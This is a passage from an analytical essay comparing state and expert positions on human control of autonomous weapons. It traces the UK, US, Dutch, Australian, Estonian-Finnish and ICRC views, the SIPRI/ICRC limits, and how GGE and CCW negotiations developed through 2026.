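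The UK government wrote in 2024 that people who decide to use these weapons must be trained to understand how to use them, what effect to expect, and that they remain accountable. Accountability can be taught in a few minutes, but the expected effect takes much longer, and a commander who has not learned it accepts responsibility for a risk that nobody has explained. A useful exercise might give commanders the same munition in scenarios set in spring and at harvest, and test whether they change the search area or refuse to launch.

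The government also asked for "suitable feedback and reporting mechanisms", and these can change who is to blame. The first strike on a new model of tractor may be an accident nobody could have foreseen. Once the crew reports it, the danger is known, and someone has to warn the other units and decide whether to withdraw the munition. If that person files the report without acting and a second farmer dies a month later, investigators will have a much clearer case against them.

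## What control at the time of use do other states and expert bodies require?

Most governments and institutions with a detailed position in Geneva share the UK's view that people control a weapon partly through design, testing and training. They differ over what a person must know, decide or be able to stop once a commander has chosen to use the weapon. The United States asks for a flexible amount of human judgement, while the Red Cross wants fixed limits that apply however good the earlier work was.

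### The American test

The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the same August session as the British one, recommends considering all the chair's touchpoints together, because a problem at one stage may have its solution at another. For example, a fault that appears in use may need to be fixed in a laboratory, and one that appears in development may require new rules of engagement.

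The two papers agree up to this point, but the United States would not call the result "human control" because it thought the term "risks obscuring the genuine challenges". It wanted to know whether a weapon carries out the intentions of its commander and operator.

The United States relied on Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy from 2012 that requires designers to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An operator might control every function of a weapon and still exercise almost no judgement, by reflexively pressing a button to approve whatever the computer recommends. A machine can also do what a person wants by taking control away from them. For example, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to fly into the ground and returns control once the danger has passed. The United States used the button example to argue for the word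 "judgment" instead of "control", whereas the organisation Article 36 used a very similar example to argue that control has to be meaningful.

"Appropriate" does not mean a fixed level of human involvement. The American officials wrote that less involvement may sometimes be better, and gave the Patriot missile system as one example. The example is awkward because elsewhere in the paper they cite accidental Patriot shoot-downs as evidence that failures often result from operator error, which better training could prevent. The RAF's board of inquiry into the lost Tornado also criticised the training, but found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules of engagement.

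The directive's rules for the time of use are more specific than the word "appropriate" suggests. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe that fits the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request more human input. The officials explained that an attack on an authorised target can still become "unintended" if the facts change before the strike, for example if the two sides agree a cease-fire. Commanders must also use a weapon consistently with its design, its testing and its operators' training. In the valley example, if the army had tested the munition only in deserts, this rule would count against launching it over farmland.

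The munition's one-hour flight limit probably satisfies the rule about time. But a commander who intended a week-long search could also satisfy it, because their intention sets the timeframe.

The paper also describes two ways to use a simple autonomous weapon lawfully without programming it to make legal assessments. A force can confine the weapon to an area that is itself a military objective, such as an enemy headquarters complex, where it works much like artillery. Or engineers can build a sensor that reacts only to a signal civilians do not produce, such as military radar frequencies. Neither method suits the munition over the valley well, because farmers use the valley and a tractor can resemble a tank.

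### Layers, plans and the last human act

Australia's position is closest to the UK's. Its 2019 working paper describes a "system of control" whose layers run from the legal framework and design through testing, training and rules of engagement to a review after use. The system includes orders for a particular operation, so Australia does not claim that good engineering is enough. But the layers are cumulative, which raises the same question as the British account of whether more control at one stage can make up for less at another.

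The Dutch government placed control mainly in the planning of an attack. It held that people exercise control in the "wider loop" of targeting, where they decide what to attack, choose the weapon and estimate the civilian harm before launch, and that they need not be able to stop the weapon afterwards. This account is narrower than the British one but in one way more demanding, because planners have to consider the specific place and day of the attack, so a state cannot meet the requirement with test results alone.

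As Amoroso and Tamburrini objected, planning is less useful against targets that turn up unexpectedly. Planning also depends on recent information, which the commander in the harvest example lacked.

In a joint 2018 paper, Estonia and Finland focused on the last human interaction with a weapon before it applies force. This gives investigators a definite moment to examine. That moment is the tap when a soldier approves a strike on a tablet, and the launch when a munition has no radio link.

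The advantage of this approach is that it can become stricter as the gap grows. If the last human act has to be an informed one, a crew launching a munition must be able to foresee events for as long as it will operate, whether that is an hour or three days. The weakness of the approach is that the last person to act may know the least, like the F-16 pilot in Ekelhof's example.

### Three kinds of control

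The fullest attempt to work out what control at the time of use involves is *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC. It drew on a two-day workshop in Stockholm in June 2019. Participants included Ekelhof and Lewis, who both defend control spread across many people; McNeish of the British defence laboratory; and Moyes of the organisation Article 36.

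Boulanin and colleagues argue that autonomy increases the distance between a person's decision to use force and its consequences. They propose three kinds of measure to deal with this:

- **Limits on the weapon.** The user restricts its targets, task, area, duration and effects, and the weapon has some means of deactivation or of failing safely.
- **Limits on the environment.** The force uses the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeps civilians out while it operates.
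- **Human supervision.** The user can watch the weapon and intervene where necessary.

For the munition over the valley, limits on the weapon would include the target profile of an armoured vehicle, the hour and area set for its search, and a small warhead. Limits on the environment might mean closing the road at both ends or waiting until after the harvest. Supervision would require a radio link and someone with the authority to call the munition off.

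These measures work best in combination because each addresses a risk the others don't. A short flight keeps the crew's information fairly fresh until the munition strikes, and a closed road stops new traffic from making that information wrong. If a farmer gets past the roadblock anyway, a supervisor may notice. If the enemy jams the radio link, the crew loses that supervision and has to rely more on the other two measures, perhaps by cutting the flight to ten minutes.

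Boulanin and colleagues give a legal test for how far a crew can go in replacing one form of control with another. The user must have "reasonable certainty about the effects" of the weapon in an attack and be able to limit them as IHL requires. If the link is jammed, the road is open and the crew cannot be reasonably certain what will happen, it should not launch. The phrase is vague enough that two careful officers could apply it differently. But the standard concerns what the user knows about an attack, so a long record of testing alone cannot satisfy it.

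Limits on the environment add most to the British position. The means of control that British delegates had listed by early 2020 covered targets, time, area and the number of strikes, but not measures such as closing a road. Closing a road can be very effective, because the number of wrong strikes depends on civilian traffic as much as on the software. But an army can seldom close roads in enemy-held territory, where it expects to find the enemy's tanks. There the crew may be able to do little more than choose a place or time with less civilian traffic.

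Boulanin and colleagues recommend that states consider the criteria for human control when they study, develop and acquire new weapons. They derive those criteria from what a user needs in an attack and then apply them to design, whereas the British account starts with the statement of military need and follows the weapon's lifecycle forward.

The order matters for issues like the missing radio link. A list of lifecycle stages would record that engineers had made a decision about it. If officials start with the attack, they have to ask whether the crew can be reasonably certain of the effects without a link. If the crew can't be, officials have found a defect in the design.

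### What the ICRC would rule out

The ICRC has since moved further towards fixed rules. In its August 2026 working paper, it asked states to keep the draft provisions on testing and on control during use, and to add two restrictions. One would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit all autonomous weapons to targeting military objectives by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships.

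One reason for the ban on targeting people is that those who are protected can be hard to recognise. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender may look much like one who is still fighting. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which an autonomous weapon that targets people would not create a significant risk of violations. It also worries that police forces or armed groups would acquire these weapons.

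The restriction to military objectives by nature would exclude objects whose status can change, like the bus, but it would also stop forces from using autonomous weapons against some lawful targets. If a commander saw enemy soldiers load ammunition into a civilian lorry, the lorry would be a lawful target, but the commander could not use an autonomous munition against it.

These restrictions differ in kind from the British standard of "context-appropriate human involvement", under which good testing or a favourable setting can justify less involvement at the time of use. The ICRC's proposals would prohibit anti-personnel autonomous weapons however well they had been tested.

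The table applies each position to a munition that searches a valley for an hour and cannot be recalled. The last column is an interpretation, because none of these states or bodies has ruled on such a case.

| Position | What people must do at the time of use | Likely result for the munition |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Exercise an appropriate level of judgement, and keep the search within the intended time | Acceptable if it does what the crew intends |
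| Australia | Add orders and limits for the operation to the earlier layers of control | Depends on all the layers together |
| Netherlands | Judge the targets, the weapon and the expected civilian harm during planning | Acceptable if planners have assessed this valley |
| Estonia and Finland | Take responsibility at the last human interaction before force | Depends on what the crew knows at launch |
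| ICRC | Attack only objectives that are military by nature, under strict limits | Acceptable against tanks in some valleys, and never against people |

### From a principle to a list of limits

The lifecycle idea entered the agreed texts early, in 2019, when the GGE affirmed eleven guiding principles. Under principle (c), the interaction between people and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, and should ensure that any use of the weapon complies with international law. The operational context and the weapon's characteristics help determine how much interaction is necessary.

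This is the UK's best diplomatic support for its account, because every delegation accepted it. But the principle does not rank the stages, so a state that wants a human decision before every strike can cite it just as easily. The GGE acknowledged that year that "clarification is needed on the type and degree of human–machine interaction".

In 2023 the UK sponsored draft articles with the United States, Australia and others. Under these articles, states would develop autonomous weapons only if users could anticipate and control the effects of an attack, as the rules on distinction and proportionality require. Engineers would therefore have to design the weapons to support a judgement that someone else would make later. The articles left responsibility for the attack with the commander and operator, and did not require anyone to approve each target.

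That year's GGE report also called for compliance with the law throughout a weapon's life cycle, and for limits on target types and on the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By then, states that disagreed about a treaty had accepted several of the limits campaigners wanted, at least in general terms.

The rolling text of December 2025, which delegates took into the 2026 talks, is more detailed. The GGE on LAWS put most of the measures for use in one part of the text and those for the rest of the life cycle in another:

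| Design, review and preparation | Use |
|---|---|
| Legal reviews of whether the law would prohibit the weapon "in some or all circumstances" | "Assessment of legal obligations by a human", within a responsible chain of command |
| Further reviews of modifications with a "significant impact" on targeting functions or effects | Limits on "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" |
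| Testing, including "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments | No significant change to the mission by the weapon itself without human intervention |
| Training and instructions for commanders and operators | Timely deactivation, or a mechanism such as self-destruction |
| Measures against automation bias and biased data | A "defined perimeter", and use only against military objects |

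The right-hand column is close to what British campaigners asked for in 2020. A state that had completed every item in the left-hand column would still have to deal with those in the right.

However, the text lists these measures only as ones that states "should" adopt, and it gives no figures for any of them. The deactivation provision contains an "and/or", so a munition with no radio link would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its flight. A state could therefore leave out supervision more easily than the other two kinds of control in the SIPRI and ICRC report.

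The sentence just before the list is stricter. It prohibits the use of these weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. Even if a munition had passed every test and review, this rule would forbid its launch if the crew had no idea how many civilians were in the area. The rule sets a kind of minimum for each attack, though lawyers would still argue about how well a crew must anticipate the effects.

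### What changed before the GGE adopted its report

In July 2026 the chair, Robert in den Bosch, turned the rolling text into a draft final report. According to the ICRC, the draft included requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, although similar wording had been missing in December. The ICRC counted these among the life-cycle requirements, whereas Human Rights Watch had wanted them among the measures for preserving control. The draft no longer limited the weapons' targets to objects that are military objectives by nature.

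The chair, In den Bosch, made further changes on 3 September, the day before the session ended. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, records the reasons. He had removed a paragraph that, in the Austrian delegate's words, "contained manufacturing and other issues". The paragraph appears to come from a provision in the December text that states would not make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. Some delegations refused to accept "shall" in the paragraph because the word sounded like treaty language, but "should" might have weakened duties that states already have.

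The deletion of the duty not to build an unlawful weapon was a loss for supporters of the lifecycle account, because that duty is control at the earliest possible stage. Delegates gave it up to reach agreement on the rest. Austria and Brazil said they regretted the deletion, and Brazil hoped that later negotiations would deal with it.

Delegates treated the paragraphs on the human role as a single package, which the chair moved to an informal evening meeting. The wording had also changed from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment", which could leave a reader unsure who or what exercises the control, because "human" no longer describes both nouns. According to another United Nations transcript, the Greek delegate preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control.

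On the last day, Türkiye's delegate said that Türkiye understood the references to control and judgement to create no new legal standards and not to require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. Few states had asked for constant direct control. The claim about legal standards matters more, because a government that accepts it could agree to all the listed limits and maintain that it was already complying.

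The adopted report also complicates the idea that a weapon has one lifecycle. Earlier drafts described an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated" combination of parts, but the final version requires only that the parts operate together. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari considers a network in which a sensor finds a target, a second part validates it and a third attacks it, with these roles changing according to circumstances. Sari points out that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination will count as the weapon. Parts that are not themselves weapons might then need a legal review.

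This widens the range of equipment that lawyers have to examine. It also means that the parts used in a strike may first be combined during the operation, after each has been tested separately. A commander could not then rely on earlier stages to have shown how the combination behaves.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

By the time the GGE finished, 76 states had backed its text as a basis for negotiations. Seventy of them were parties to the CCW, a majority of its membership, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), campaigners complained that the GGE's report did not reflect all the progress delegates had made, but still considered it a sufficient foundation for a treaty.

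The parties met in Geneva that November to decide what to do with it. A clear majority initially supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), which is openly critical of the result, describes how the wording changed through the last night of the conference. The "protocol" became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

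The parties postponed deciding whether the instrument will be legally binding. Their mandate does not require the GGE to set a minimum level of human control or to include the limits on targets, duration, area and number of strikes. Delegates can still add these provisions, since they have already agreed on much of the language, but any state can block them. If the provisions stay in the text, the same states can refuse to make them binding.

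Until then, existing law is the only common minimum standard. States that want a more specific standard sooner could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The UK joined both treaties, although the United States and Russia joined neither. A new treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the most heavily armed states might again stay out.

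The UK could also write the four limits from the December text into its own rules without waiting for the GGE to finish in 2028.
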